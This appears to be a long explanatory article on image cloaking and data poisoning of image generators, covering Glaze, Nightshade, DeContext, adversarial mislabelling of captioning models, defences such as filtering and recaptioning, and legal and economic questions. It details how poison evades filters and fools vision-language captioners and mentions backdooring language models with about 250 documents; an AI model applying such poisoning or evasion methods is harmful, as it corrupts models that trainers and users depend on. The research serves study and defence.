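Some newer generators can copy a style from a picture without fine-tuning. The user supplies the picture with an instruction such as "paint a castle in this style". In FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model of this kind, the encoder computes the picture's latent, and the program places the latent's tokens next to those of the instruction and the image in progress. Through attention, each part of the new image can draw on any part of the reference picture.

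No weights change in this process, so a cloak can only alter the information the model extracts from this one picture, not create a lasting false association in the model. The cloaked share of the artist's portfolio also matters less, because a single uncloaked picture may be enough for copying.

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, studied how to block such copying for photographs of faces. They first tried AdvDM's approach, searching for a perturbation that raises the model's prediction error. Even with full access to FLUX.1 Kontext, this caused only slight blur and odd lighting. On photographs from CelebA-HQ, the similarity between the generated face and the original fell only from 0.79 to 0.68. Raising the prediction error is therefore a weak approach here, even when the perturbation doesn't have to transfer to another model.

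They then disabled the attention from the new image to the reference, and the model produced a picture based on the text alone. Their method, DeContext, tries to achieve the same effect by changing only the reference's pixels. It searches for a perturbation that lowers

$$r_{\text{ctx}} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{k \in C} A_{qk}$$

averaged over the selected parts of the network. Here $Q$ contains the tokens of the new image, $C$ those of the reference, and $A_{qk}$ is the attention weight from one to the other. For each token of the new image, the weights over all the tokens sum to one, so $r_{\text{ctx}}$ is the share of attention that goes to the reference. The search runs for 800 steps, drawing a random instruction from a pool of 60 each time. It concentrates on the noisiest stage of generation, where the reference has the most influence.

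With DeContext, the similarity on CelebA-HQ fell to 0.12, and the generated images still showed realistic faces, but of somebody else. The size of the drop varied considerably with the instruction. The similarity fell from 0.60 to 0.07 when the user asked for the person to look very angry, but only from 0.72 to 0.36 when the user asked for the person to look at a mirror. DeContext also worked on a second editing model, Step1X-Edit, where the similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.13.

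These results show that protection against reference copying is possible when the owner knows the model and can compute gradients through it. Shen and colleagues leave transfer to unknown models for future work, and an artist usually cannot compute gradients through a closed commercial generator. The researchers call older protections useless against these editors, but their main comparison ran the older cloaks on the kinds of model they were designed for, so it does not measure how badly the cloaks fail on FLUX. The main results concern a person's identity rather than an artist's style. A painter would need to know whether the output keeps her brushwork and colours, which a face recognition score cannot measure.

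### Copying from a description

A mimic can also turn a picture into a text prompt and give that prompt to an ordinary generator. One tool, PEZ, uses CLIP to search for a prompt that matches the picture. After Glaze's release, outsiders tried this on *Musa Victoriosa*, a painting by Karla Ortiz and the first artwork published with a Glaze cloak. Shan and colleagues report that Glaze withstood PEZ in initial tests, but they show only this painting and give no success rate.

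They attribute the result to the change in the picture's features. That explanation is uncertain, because Glaze shifts the picture's latent in the generator's encoder, and PEZ does not use that encoder. The imitation may instead have failed because a short prompt captures a painter's style poorly. Running the same test on the uncloaked painting would help show whether this was the cause.

A person or a multimodal model can also describe a picture's style in ordinary words, for example "loose watercolour with muted greens and hard white edges". The captioning model in the Glaze experiments correctly described the content of cloaked pictures, but no test here measures whether cloaks mislead descriptions of style. If the description is accurate, the cloak cannot affect the generated image, because the generator receives only the words.

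## Whether poison gets through a real training pipeline

A poison image has more chances to fail in training a base model than in fine-tuning a model on one artist's work. Someone fine-tuning can pick the pictures by hand, while the trainer of a base model collects millions and selects them with software. Suppose an illustrator posts a Nightshade picture that looks like a dog but has a latent resembling a cat's. A scraper has to find the picture, and it has to pass a duplicate check and several filters. The trainer may then replace its caption with one written by another model.

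### Collection

Getting chosen images into a training set can be cheap. LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned images, lists web addresses instead of storing the pictures, so whoever owns an address decides what the next trainer downloads from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack through addresses that anyone could have bought for a total of $1,000. The researchers simulated it by replacing 1,000 images in a local copy, 0.00025% of the dataset, and leaving the captions unchanged. They trained a CLIP-type model on this copy, and in 60% of cases it misclassified the one picture they were targeting. Changing a model's answer for one picture is much easier than changing what a generator draws for a word, so this result doesn't show how many images Nightshade needs.

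The site that hosts the illustrator's picture may shrink or compress it before a scraper copies it. The developers of Glaze and Nightshade designed both tools to withstand cropping, compression and resampling, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI*.

Kudurru, a tool from the startup Spawning, acts as scrapers download images. It detects attempts to collect large numbers of images from a site, and the site's owner can then block the scraper or send it different images from the ones it requested. TRT World reported that more than a thousand websites had joined before Nightshade's release. If the scraper keeps the original captions, the substitutes work like mislabelled images and are just as easy to spot.

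### Duplicates and filters

Many developers remove duplicate images before training. The main Nightshade experiments did not include this step, but it should have little effect on poison images made from different photographs, which look no more alike than other pictures of the same subject. It has more effect when one poison image appears on several sites, because the copies would count only once. If the unaltered original is still online, software that looks for near-duplicates may also match the two versions and keep the clean one.

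Poison images produce a high loss on an existing model, so a trainer can compute the loss for every image-caption pair and discard the pairs with the highest loss. When Shan and colleagues tried this, the filter found 47% of the Nightshade images. A stricter filter would also discard clean pictures of unfamiliar things, which have a high loss too. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that these are often the pictures a trainer most needs in an update.

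Another common filter uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture. It found 89% of the mislabelled images but only 47% of Nightshade's images, which have accurate captions.

If a trainer used either filter on 200 Nightshade images, about 106 would remain. In the earlier tests, 100 were enough to corrupt a concept 85% of the time. Of 1,000 mislabelled images, the caption filter would leave 110, well short of the 500 or more that this cruder attack needs. If a trainer applied both filters and they caught images independently, about 56 of the 200 Nightshade images would remain, close to the number at which Shan and colleagues first saw any effect.

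Shan and colleagues also considered watching for concepts that suddenly become more frequent. This is hard on the open web, where a new film about dragons can make pictures of them more common without any poisoning.

These are all general checks. LightShed, a detector trained on Nightshade's own output, does far better, with 99.98% accuracy. Someone training a model could use such a detector to discard nearly all of the poisoned images.

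### Why a correct new caption leaves the attack working

Wu and colleagues, from the same Chicago group, surveyed the documentation of 13 image generators. Three had no information on their training data or captions. Nine of the other ten were explicitly documented as using pictures from the internet. Every documented model since OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in 2023 used captions written by a vision-language model, which takes in an image and produces text. OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models, while the others used public ones.

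Recaptioning defeats mislabelling, because a captioning model given a picture of a cat replaces the false word "dog" with "cat". To test whether it also defeats Nightshade, Shan and colleagues used BLIP, an open captioning model, to write new captions for the training images. The attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points.

The illustrator's picture shows a dog, and the captioning model describes it as one. The captioning model's image encoder differs from the generator's, so the perturbation that makes the generator's latent resemble a cat's has little effect on it. The trainer then pairs the word "dog" with the cat-like latent, as the attack requires. A new caption can even help the attack if the original ALT text was a file name or didn't mention the dog.

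Poison aimed at an artist's name is probably more vulnerable, because a captioning model given a little-known painter's picture of a castle will tend to describe the castle and leave out her name. The generator then can't learn a false association with the name, but it also can't learn her real style under that name, and preventing that may have been her goal.

### Making the captioning model write the wrong caption

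Wu and colleagues turned recaptioning into a way of attacking the generator. To make it produce statues for the prompt "cat", they start with a picture of a statue, $x_r$, and a picture of a cat, $x_t$, and search for a perturbation that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\, \phi(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \epsilon$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder of the captioning model and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change, 16/255 in most tests. People still see a statue, but the captioning model describes a cat. The trainer has now produced a mislabelled pair without the attacker writing a single caption.

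This attack, *adversarial mislabelling*, needs no access to the generator because the false information is in the text. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage over clean-label poison, which they expect to have little effect on models other than its surrogate. But their group's own Nightshade tests had success rates of 72% to 90% across different models. The advantage may still be real for newer generators. One set of mislabelled images succeeded in 95% of cases on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% on SDXL and 99% on the transformer model FLUX.

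The researchers tested three open captioning models on two image collections. They counted a caption as wrong only if it named the intended false concept, did not name the real one, and matched the target picture better than the real picture according to CLIP. On average, 72% of the altered images in the first collection and 91% in the second were captioned wrongly by this standard. The second collection consists mostly of detailed photographs, while many pictures in the first have plain backgrounds, where a perturbation is harder to hide.

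All the poison images in the training tests had already received a wrong caption. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned on 12,500 image-caption pairs, with up to 125 poison images for each of 25 concepts. The attack succeeded 58% of the time with 25 poison images per concept, 82% with 50 and 95% with 125, compared with 9% for an unpoisoned model. At 125 images per concept, a quarter of the training set was poison, a far larger share than anyone could expect in a commercial update. A better test is the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, of which 2.5% were poison. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on that model.

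Wu and colleagues also found that their images often did more damage than ordinary mislabelled ones. The difference was clear on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (95% versus 85%) but disappeared on FLUX, where ordinary mislabelling reached 100%.

### Defending the captioning model

A trainer can compress or blur a copy of each picture before captioning it, then train on the untouched original. This avoids the main drawback of cleaning, which is that the generator learns from damaged images. Wu and colleagues tried three such treatments, and then adapted the attack by including a simulation of JPEG compression in the search:

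| Treatment before captioning | Wrong captions, basic attack | Wrong captions, adapted attack | Poisoning success, basic attack | Poisoning success, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

Filtering by caption match removed all of the basic poison at a setting that also discarded 5% of clean pairs. The adapted attack raised the match between the altered picture and the false caption during the search, and the filter then removed only 6% of the poison. Filters for image quality and caption quality caught almost none of the poison, even in the basic attack.

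These results are for an attacker who knows the trainer's defences in detail, including which model scores the captions. That is a sensible assumption for a stress test, but an artist attacking a company that keeps its methods secret would probably know less.

The cleaning method DiffPure cut the adapted attack's rate of wrong captions to 1.7%. It also damaged the clean pictures so much that over a quarter of the training set would have fallen below the usual standard for caption match. Cleaning 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one GPU, or about 45 seconds each. At that rate, 600 million images would take 7.5 million GPU-hours, fifty times the training time of the first Stable Diffusion, though the cleaning ran on a slower GPU. But Wu and colleagues used an old DiffPure model, and newer ones clean images much better, so the loss of quality is probably avoidable.

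A trainer can also caption images with several models, as Nvidia did for its generator SANA. When the trainer used three captioning models and chose fairly randomly among their captions, poisoning succeeded in 60% of cases. Success rose to 84% when the trainer always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, because the adapted attack had been optimised for a high score.

Captioning models that the attacker cannot inspect are harder to fool. The basic attack made such models give wrong captions to fewer than 1% of the altered images. Wu and colleagues then optimised each perturbation against eight public image encoders at once, and the rate of wrong captions rose to 73% for LLaVA, 81% for BLIP-3 and 19% for CogVLM. They attribute CogVLM's lower rate to its newer and differently trained encoder. If they are right, switching to a new captioning model would be a simple defence, even against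 poisoned images the trainer already has.

The improved attack fooled Microsoft's commercial captioning service with 42% of the images and Google's with 45%. The team could check each image with about five queries, for a small fee, and kept only those that worked. After fine-tuning on them, Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave wrong images in 82% and 73% of cases, respectively. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) is later evidence that captioning models remain easy to mislead. Its attack changed 7 of an image's 577 patches and produced a caption of the attacker's choice 94% to 96% of the time.

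Adversarial mislabelling has a drawback for artists that Nightshade doesn't. The mislabelling perturbation targets the captioning model, so the generator may still receive a fairly normal latent of an artist's painting and learn her brushwork, but associate it with the wrong words. Wu and colleagues have published their code and plan a version called Hemlock for artists.

### How many images a full-size model would take

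Nobody has tested Nightshade on a commercial-scale training run, but the 2% ratio from Shan and colleagues' experiments can be extrapolated. "Dragon" and related words cover 0.104% of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pairs, or 624,000 images, and 2% of that is about 12,500 poison images. For a dataset of 5 billion pairs with the same share of dragon images, the number would be 104,000.

If a filter catches 47% of poison images, artists have to get about 23,500 into the collection for 12,500 to remain. They would also need to agree on what a dragon should turn into, because images that teach the model different meanings for "dragon" partly cancel out. Without coordination, if people poison whatever they happen to post and the mix of concepts matches the rest of the web, reaching 2% poison for every concept would take 12 million images.

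About 100 poison images can corrupt a concept in an update of 100,000 images, which makes such an update a much easier target. The 2% ratio would predict only two for "dragon", which is surely too few because the model has already been trained on dragons. The ratio is therefore unreliable for small updates, and it might fail at very large scales too. Ben Zhao, a Chicago professor who helped develop both tools, gave a similar order of magnitude in 2023, saying that serious damage to the largest models would take thousands of poison images (AIPressRoom, *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*). Some attacks do not need more poison as the dataset grows. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) mentions a 2025 finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes.

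### Adoption and evidence from deployed models

Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, according to Shan and colleagues. By June 2025, Glaze and Nightshade together had almost nine million, the University of Cambridge reported. Several companies also asked the Chicago team about using Nightshade on their own content.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many poisoned images are in circulation, because one person may download several versions and never post a poisoned picture. Processing images is also slow. The artist Zakuga, who runs each new piece through Nightshade and then Glaze, told Scientific American that a single image can take hours.

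There is no good public evidence that poison images have damaged a deployed generator. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article on poisoning tools, says that the tools' broad effectiveness is impossible to prove and that most large AI companies rarely discuss the subject. OpenAI has acknowledged that its bots encounter poisoning attempts, but this doesn't show that any have succeeded. When Wu and colleagues told Microsoft that they could mislead its captioning service, the company replied that the work had no security impact.

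This silence is weak evidence either way. A company that found a corrupted concept before release could restore an earlier version of the model and tell nobody. But if poison had badly damaged a public model's images for a common word, users would probably have noticed. Outsiders could look for subtler damage by comparing how successive versions of a generator draw concepts that artists are known to have poisoned heavily.

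### Deterrence

The Chicago group's main argument for Nightshade is that it could deter unlicensed training, which doesn't require it to ruin a commercial model. Trainers can ignore opt-out lists without penalty, since outsiders cannot verify who respected them. Zhao argues in Scientific American that poison could make training on scraped images slower and more expensive, which would give companies a reason to pay for licences. Communications of the ACM reports that he aims to make training on unlicensed work too risky. The poison would mainly affect trainers who ignore opt-outs, although others could still download a poisoned picture that somebody had reposted elsewhere.

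In simple terms, a company would save money by licensing pictures when

$$L < F + qD$$

where $L$ is the price of the licences, $F$ the cost of filtering scraped images, $q$ the chance that poison ruins a training run and $D$ the cost of repeating it. Take the $600,000 that the first Stable Diffusion cost to train and assume a 10% chance of ruin. The expected loss is $60,000, or a hundredth of a cent for each of 600 million images. Even for a run costing a thousand times as much, it is only ten cents per image. The risk of a ruined run is therefore unlikely to pay for much licensing by itself. Expensive filtering, delays and legal claims over the scraping would have to add to it.

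TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* objects that AI companies already filter and review their data, so a commercial system is much harder to poison than many activists hope. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum adds that companies may have private cleaning tools better than the published ones. A cheap and accurate detector would lower both $F$ and $q$ and remove most of the deterrent. But if the trainer responds by discarding the poisoned pictures, the artist has kept her work out of the model, which opt-out lists failed to guarantee. Her protection fails only if the trainer can remove the perturbation and train on the picture.

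Poisoning may also harm hobbyists and university groups more than the large companies that artists are most angry about. A hundred poisoned images can corrupt a concept in a small update, while corrupting one in a large company's dataset might take more than ten thousand. Large companies can also better afford filters and licences. TechRadar raises a related concern about hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models often use narrower data with fewer checks. Nightshade's poison is unlikely to reach a hospital system trained on medical scans, but it could reach a small image generator whose makers took a public dataset in good faith. Supporters of poisoning can reply that such makers also benefit from work the artists never agreed to supply.

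People who rely on a poisoned model may not know that its output is wrong. The Stuff article by Monash University academics describes poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience against practices that violate people's rights, but acknowledges that users trust AI systems too much and that the errors could harm them. Zhao has admitted that others might use the technique maliciously.

The law is unsettled. The Monash academics think penalties might apply under American or British computer misuse law, and interfering with a model would probably breach the company's terms of service. *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon*, a post on HubSpot's marketing blog, finds no direct US precedent and suggests a company might compare using Nightshade to knowingly sharing a computer virus under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An abstract in the Schneier on Security post *Adversarial Machine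 Learning and the CFAA* (2020) lists poisoning among attacks whose legal risk depends on how courts interpret that act.

A court might treat an artist differently from a hacker, because she posts the file on her own page and the company chooses to download it, perhaps against her stated wishes. But she adds the perturbation to make the company's model worse, and saying so publicly could count against her. A cloak like Glaze seems easier to defend, because she uses it to stop models from copying her own style.

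Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist manipulation of their training data, as Segre's *Envenenar la IA* explains, but an ordinary art generator probably isn't in that category. The newspaper also describes a debate over whether people who poison a model could be liable if it later harms someone else. It would be hard to hold one artist responsible for a wrong picture when thousands of poison images from different people contributed to it, but the organisers of a coordinated campaign would be easier to identify.

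## Why the generator reacts and the viewer does not

The generator reacts and the viewer does not partly because the cloaking program searches for changes with exactly that effect. It looks for the pixel changes that move the latent most, within a budget meant to rule out changes people would notice. Nobody can run the same search against a viewer, because it requires the exact parameters of the system it is supposed to mislead. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that nobody has that kind of access to the brain.

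A search can find changes that affect the encoder but escape a viewer's notice only if the encoder is sensitive to patterns that people overlook. Changes that people notice but the encoder ignores should be much rarer. The decoder has to rebuild the picture from the latent, so the latent must record nearly everything a viewer would notice.

### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this sensitivity with a single linear unit, which multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights, the unit's output for a picture $x$ is $w^\top x$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $w^\top \delta$. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The output then moves furthest if every value changes by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

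$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top\delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ the average size of a weight.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. With a cap of 8/255, the chosen changes move the output by about 24,700 times $m$. If the signs are random instead, roughly half of the changes push the output up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. For weights of equal size, the total is then typically only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 28 times $m$. The chosen signs therefore move the output $\sqrt{n}$, or about 887, times as far as random signs. If the signs of the weights are irregular, a viewer sees much the same faint grain in both cases.

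The ratio does not depend on $\epsilon$, so a weaker cloak keeps the same advantage over random noise of equal strength. The ratio doubles when the picture's width and height double. Unequal weights reduce it somewhat, to about 708 if the weights follow a bell curve. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", because the unit responds to whatever lines up with its weights even when other signals in the picture are much stronger.

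Experiments with handwritten digits in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" show that random noise has little in common with a computed perturbation. A network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by computed perturbations. Training a network on digits with random noise of the same strength lowered this error rate only to 86.2%, while training on digits with computed perturbations lowered it to 17.9%.

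### How real encoders differ from the linear unit

The figure of 887 is an upper limit for a unit that gives equal weight to the whole picture. A number in an encoder's latent depends mostly on the region around its own position. With the usual compression factor of 8, each position corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 colour values. If the number depended only on that block, the ratio would be about 14. The regions overlap and are considerably larger than one block, so the true ratio should lie between 14 and 887.

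A cloak also has to move many of the 16,384 numbers in the latent that Stable Diffusion 1.5 computes for a 512-by-512 picture, and a pixel change that moves one number the right way may move its neighbour the wrong way. Goodfellow and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, where a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every category.

Encoders are not linear. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called the linear account of these examples "currently generally accepted", but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that account's main assumption on image classifiers. These classifiers divide the space of possible pictures into regions and behave linearly within each one. If the linear account were right, a picture and its altered copy would usually fall in the same region. They fell in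 different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

This is good evidence against the idea that a network stays linear all the way from the original to the altered picture. It is weaker evidence against the idea that many small effects add up, because a program can recompute the best direction whenever the network's response changes. Glaze recomputes it 500 times for each picture.

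### Encoder or denoiser

A picture passes through the encoder before the denoiser, so either could be the sensitive part. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared the two using AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist. They put pixels and latents on a common scale and measured the largest change to any single value. The change in the latent could be ten times that in the pixels, even with AdvDM, whose objective is to raise the denoiser's error.

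They then encoded the protected pictures and decoded them again without the denoiser. The results already had the flaws that appeared in full edits, such as garish colours with AdvDM or traces of the target image with PhotoGuard and Mist. They also skipped the encoder and perturbed the latent directly, with a budget nearly ten times the usual one for pixels, and the denoiser's noise predictions remained reasonable.

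Another piece of evidence comes from their attempt to make AdvDM cheaper. Leaving out constants, the gradient that AdvDM follows is a product of three factors:

$$(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\;\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}$$

The gradient that guides the search is a product of three factors: the denoiser's current error, how strongly its prediction responds to the latent, and how strongly the latent responds to the pixels. Xue and colleagues dropped the second factor, which halved the computing time and memory, and they report no loss of protection. This suggests that the search does not depend on the denoiser's sensitivity, since ignoring it should otherwise have ruined the search. They also found that a search that lowers the denoiser's error protects pictures too, by making edits of them blurred.

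*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reached the same conclusion in small-scale experiments. It compared the denoiser's internal values for clean and perturbed inputs and found that the differences grew in the middle of the network but shrank by the output. The paper suggests that the network's shortcut connections may reduce the differences by carrying less-processed information past the layers where the disturbance builds up.

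The noise in the denoiser's input is another likely reason. Training teaches the denoiser to handle random noise of every strength, but the experiments with digits suggest that this alone gives little protection against computed perturbations. It probably matters more that the program draws new noise every time the denoiser runs, because the owner cannot know that noise in advance and has to find a change that works for most possible draws.

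### Generators without an encoder

A few diffusion models work directly on pixels and have no encoder to attack. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, used AdvDM's objective on models of both kinds, edited the perturbed pictures and compared the results with edits of the originals. The table shows how much the perturbation raised the FID, so a high number means that it spoiled the edits:

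| Model | Works on | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | +68 | +134 | +181 |
| DiT | Latents | +36 | +55 | +89 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| DeepFloyd, first stage | Pixels | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepFloyd, second stage | Pixels | +2 | −3 | +1 |

Even at 16/255, the perturbations hardly affected the pixel-based models. DiT uses a transformer as its denoiser, so the difference is not specific to the older U-Net design. Some of the robustness of DeepFloyd's first stage may come from its low resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, at which the ratio in the linear example falls from 887 to 111. Low resolution cannot explain the robustness of the other two pixel-based models, which work at 256 by 256.

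A latent diffusion model and DeepFloyd also differed when used to clean protected pictures. Edits of unprotected pictures had an FID of 166, and protecting the pictures with AdvDM raised it to 297. Xue and Chen then added a little noise to the protected pictures and had a diffusion model remove it. The FID stayed at 300 with the latent diffusion model but fell to 161 with DeepFloyd, which had removed the protection.

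One result from the Nightshade study is hard to reconcile with this. Poison computed on SDXL corrupted concepts in DeepFloyd 90% of the time, even though DeepFloyd has no image encoder that could turn a slightly altered dog into something like a cat. Xue and Chen tested editing, while Shan and colleagues trained the model on the poison, and training may pick up patterns that do not affect a single edit. Shan and colleagues may also have counted general damage to the images as a successful attack. Checking whether the poisoned DeepFloyd produced cats when prompted for dogs would help decide between these explanations.

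*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025) challenged the claim that pixel-based models resist perturbations. Its method searches for perturbations that push the denoiser's internal features away from those of the original picture, rather than ones that raise the error in the denoiser's output. These perturbations did spoil edits by pixel-based models, so the denoiser has weaknesses of its own, which earlier methods missed because they measured only its final prediction. But the perturbations were still more visible than those that work against latent models, so the encoder remains the easier target.

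### Does the encoder amplify or dampen?

*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the tenfold figure. For each number in the latent, the encoder in these generators outputs a mean and a variance, and the program draws the number at random from the distribution they define. Qiu and colleagues estimated a Lipschitz constant for each output, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. Across five encoders, including those of Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL, the constant averaged 0.78 for the mean and 6.46 for the variance. A constant below 1 means the output changes less than the input. Cloaks like Glaze work by moving the mean, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that the encoder weakens them.

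The two findings may be compatible, because a picture has 48 times as many values as its latent. Suppose the constants refer to ordinary Euclidean distance, and a cloak changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$. Its total length is $\epsilon\sqrt{786{,}432}$. If the encoder multiplies that length by 0.78 and spreads the result over 16,384 numbers, the typical change to each is

$$0.78\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{786{,}432}{16{,}384}} \approx 5.4\,\epsilon$$

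With a constant of 0.78, the total distance shrinks, but a typical number in the latent can still move at most about five times as far as each pixel value did, and some numbers can move farther. A random perturbation would move them far less.

Qiu and colleagues also compared latents from 24 existing protections and found that the protected ones stayed much closer to the originals than to the intended targets. A faint cloak therefore moves the latent a long way relative to the cloak's size, but not far enough to replace the picture's content. Their tool, VOID, is designed to make the latent more random through the more sensitive variance output. In their tests, which outsiders have yet to confirm, the average FID of the mimic's images rose to 365, compared with 113 for the strongest older protection.

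### What the denoiser contributes

None of this makes the denoiser irrelevant to the design of a cloak. Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, compared both kinds of attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 4/255. The figures below are for paintings. A low structural similarity between a painting and its edit means strong protection against editing, and a high flaw score means poor imitations after fine-tuning with LoRA:

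| Protection | Structural similarity after editing | Flaw score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 22.9 |
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 0.62 | 37.5 |
| AdvDM (denoiser) | 0.30 | 34.0 |
| Anti-DreamBooth (denoiser) | 0.30 | 46.7 |

PhotoGuard had no effect on the structure of the edits, while AdvDM halved the similarity. The encoder could still be the weak part, because AdvDM also acts only through the encoder and so has to shift the latent too. PhotoGuard aims this shift at a fixed image, whereas AdvDM uses the denoiser's error to look for a direction that does damage. Most likely, the encoder makes a large shift possible and the denoiser determines which shifts matter.

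### What human vision leaves out

People see a difference in brightness only if it exceeds a threshold, which is lowest for fairly coarse patterns and rises steeply for very fine ones. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, participants sat 61 cm from a picture about 15 cm wide, so it filled 14.2 degrees of their view. If such a picture is 512 pixels wide, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has 18 cycles of light and dark per degree. From twice as far away, it has about 36, which is close to the limit of normal eyesight even for black and white stripes. Viewing distance does not change the pixel values an encoder receives.

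Sharp vision also covers only about the central five degrees, according to Elsayed and colleagues, and falls off steadily outside them. Somebody looking at the middle of that picture sees about a tenth of it sharply. She can move her eyes to examine the rest, but she never sees all its fine detail at once, and a cloak spreads its effect over the whole picture. People are also less sensitive to fine variations in colour than in brightness, while an encoder receives the red, green and blue values equally weighted.

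Texture raises the viewer's threshold further, because the surrounding contrast masks a faint grain. The linear unit has no such masking, because its response to the altered picture is $w^\top x + w^\top \delta$, and the second term is the same whether $x$ shows sky or leaves. Real generators probably fall between the viewer and the linear unit, since Kang and colleagues found that artworks with complex texture were harder to protect.

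People recognise what a picture shows largely from shape and context. A viewer recognises a painted harbour from the outlines of the boats, the line of the quay and how they fit together. Noise that shifts pixels by a few brightness levels alters none of these, and if it slightly blurs one edge, the viewer can still recognise the harbour from the rest of the scene. The visual cortex also has many more connections running backwards than forwards, as Elsayed and colleagues note, so what a person already recognises can influence how she interprets the details. The classifiers in their study, like a generator's encoder, process an image in a single forward pass.

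The encoder's task doesn't require it to recognise the harbour, so nothing in that task makes it rely more on the outline of a boat than on the grain of the paper.

### The viewer is not retrained

A mimic's model changes its weights in response to the cloaked pictures, so a faint difference in the input causes a lasting change in the model's behavior. To test this directly, Zheng and colleagues measured the error that cloaked pictures caused in the original denoiser, fine-tuned the model on those pictures, and then measured its error on clean ones. With their own protection, ACE, the two errors had a cosine similarity of −0.30, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, as expected if the model had learned to correct for the cloaks.

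Two unrelated arrays of that size would typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero, so −0.30 is very unlikely to be chance. But the reversed pattern accounts for only about 9% of the squared size of the new error. The rest must come from something else, such as ordinary changes during fine-tuning.

A generator trained on cloaked watercolours adjusts its weights over thousands of steps to fit details that a person cannot see, then produces new pictures from what it has learned. A person who looks at the watercolours does neither. This difference partly explains why Glaze and Nightshade affect generators but not viewers. It doesn't explain PhotoGuard, which disrupts edits by a model whose weights stay fixed.

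### Experiments on people

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that mislead classifiers also affect people. They showed 38 participants pictures from pairs of categories, such as cats and dogs, and asked them to choose the category of each picture. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. This short exposure leaves little time for the brain's feedback connections to act and causes enough mistakes on ordinary pictures to reveal a small effect of the perturbations.

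The team computed each perturbation against ten classifiers at once, because a change that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead another. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the outer parts of the image as the eye does, so the perturbation could not depend on detail that participants would be unable to see.

A perturbation might reduce accuracy just by making the picture worse. To check, Elsayed and colleagues turned some of the perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept their strength but destroyed their alignment with the picture. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog". If the perturbation only damaged the picture, it should not favour either answer.

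In the experiment, the perturbations did influence people's choices. This rules out the claim that such patterns have no effect on human vision, but people look at cloaked art under very different conditions. The perturbations had a strength of 32/255, four times the 8/255 cap in AdvDM's main test, and participants could notice them on the screen. The researchers chose that strength so that someone with unlimited time would still name the right animal. The effect was therefore on what people reported after a glimpse, while visitors to an artist's website can look for as long as they like.

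Later experiments removed some of these restrictions. Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given an adversarial image, and their guesses were better than chance. This doesn't mean the images misled them, since a person can see why a machine might call a pattern a baseball without mistaking it for one. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found small biases when people had to choose between two options. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) produced small image changes that altered the category people saw.

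All four studies used attacks on classifiers, which push images toward a named category. A style cloak pushes an image toward a point in one encoder's latent space and is not designed to transfer to human vision, so it should influence viewers less. A forced-choice experiment could measure this influence. Participants would see two copies of the same watercolour, one with a cloak that targets cubism and one with the same cloak upside down, and say which looks more cubist. For Nightshade, they would say which of two pictures of a dog looks more like a cat.

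## What the difference shows about learned representations

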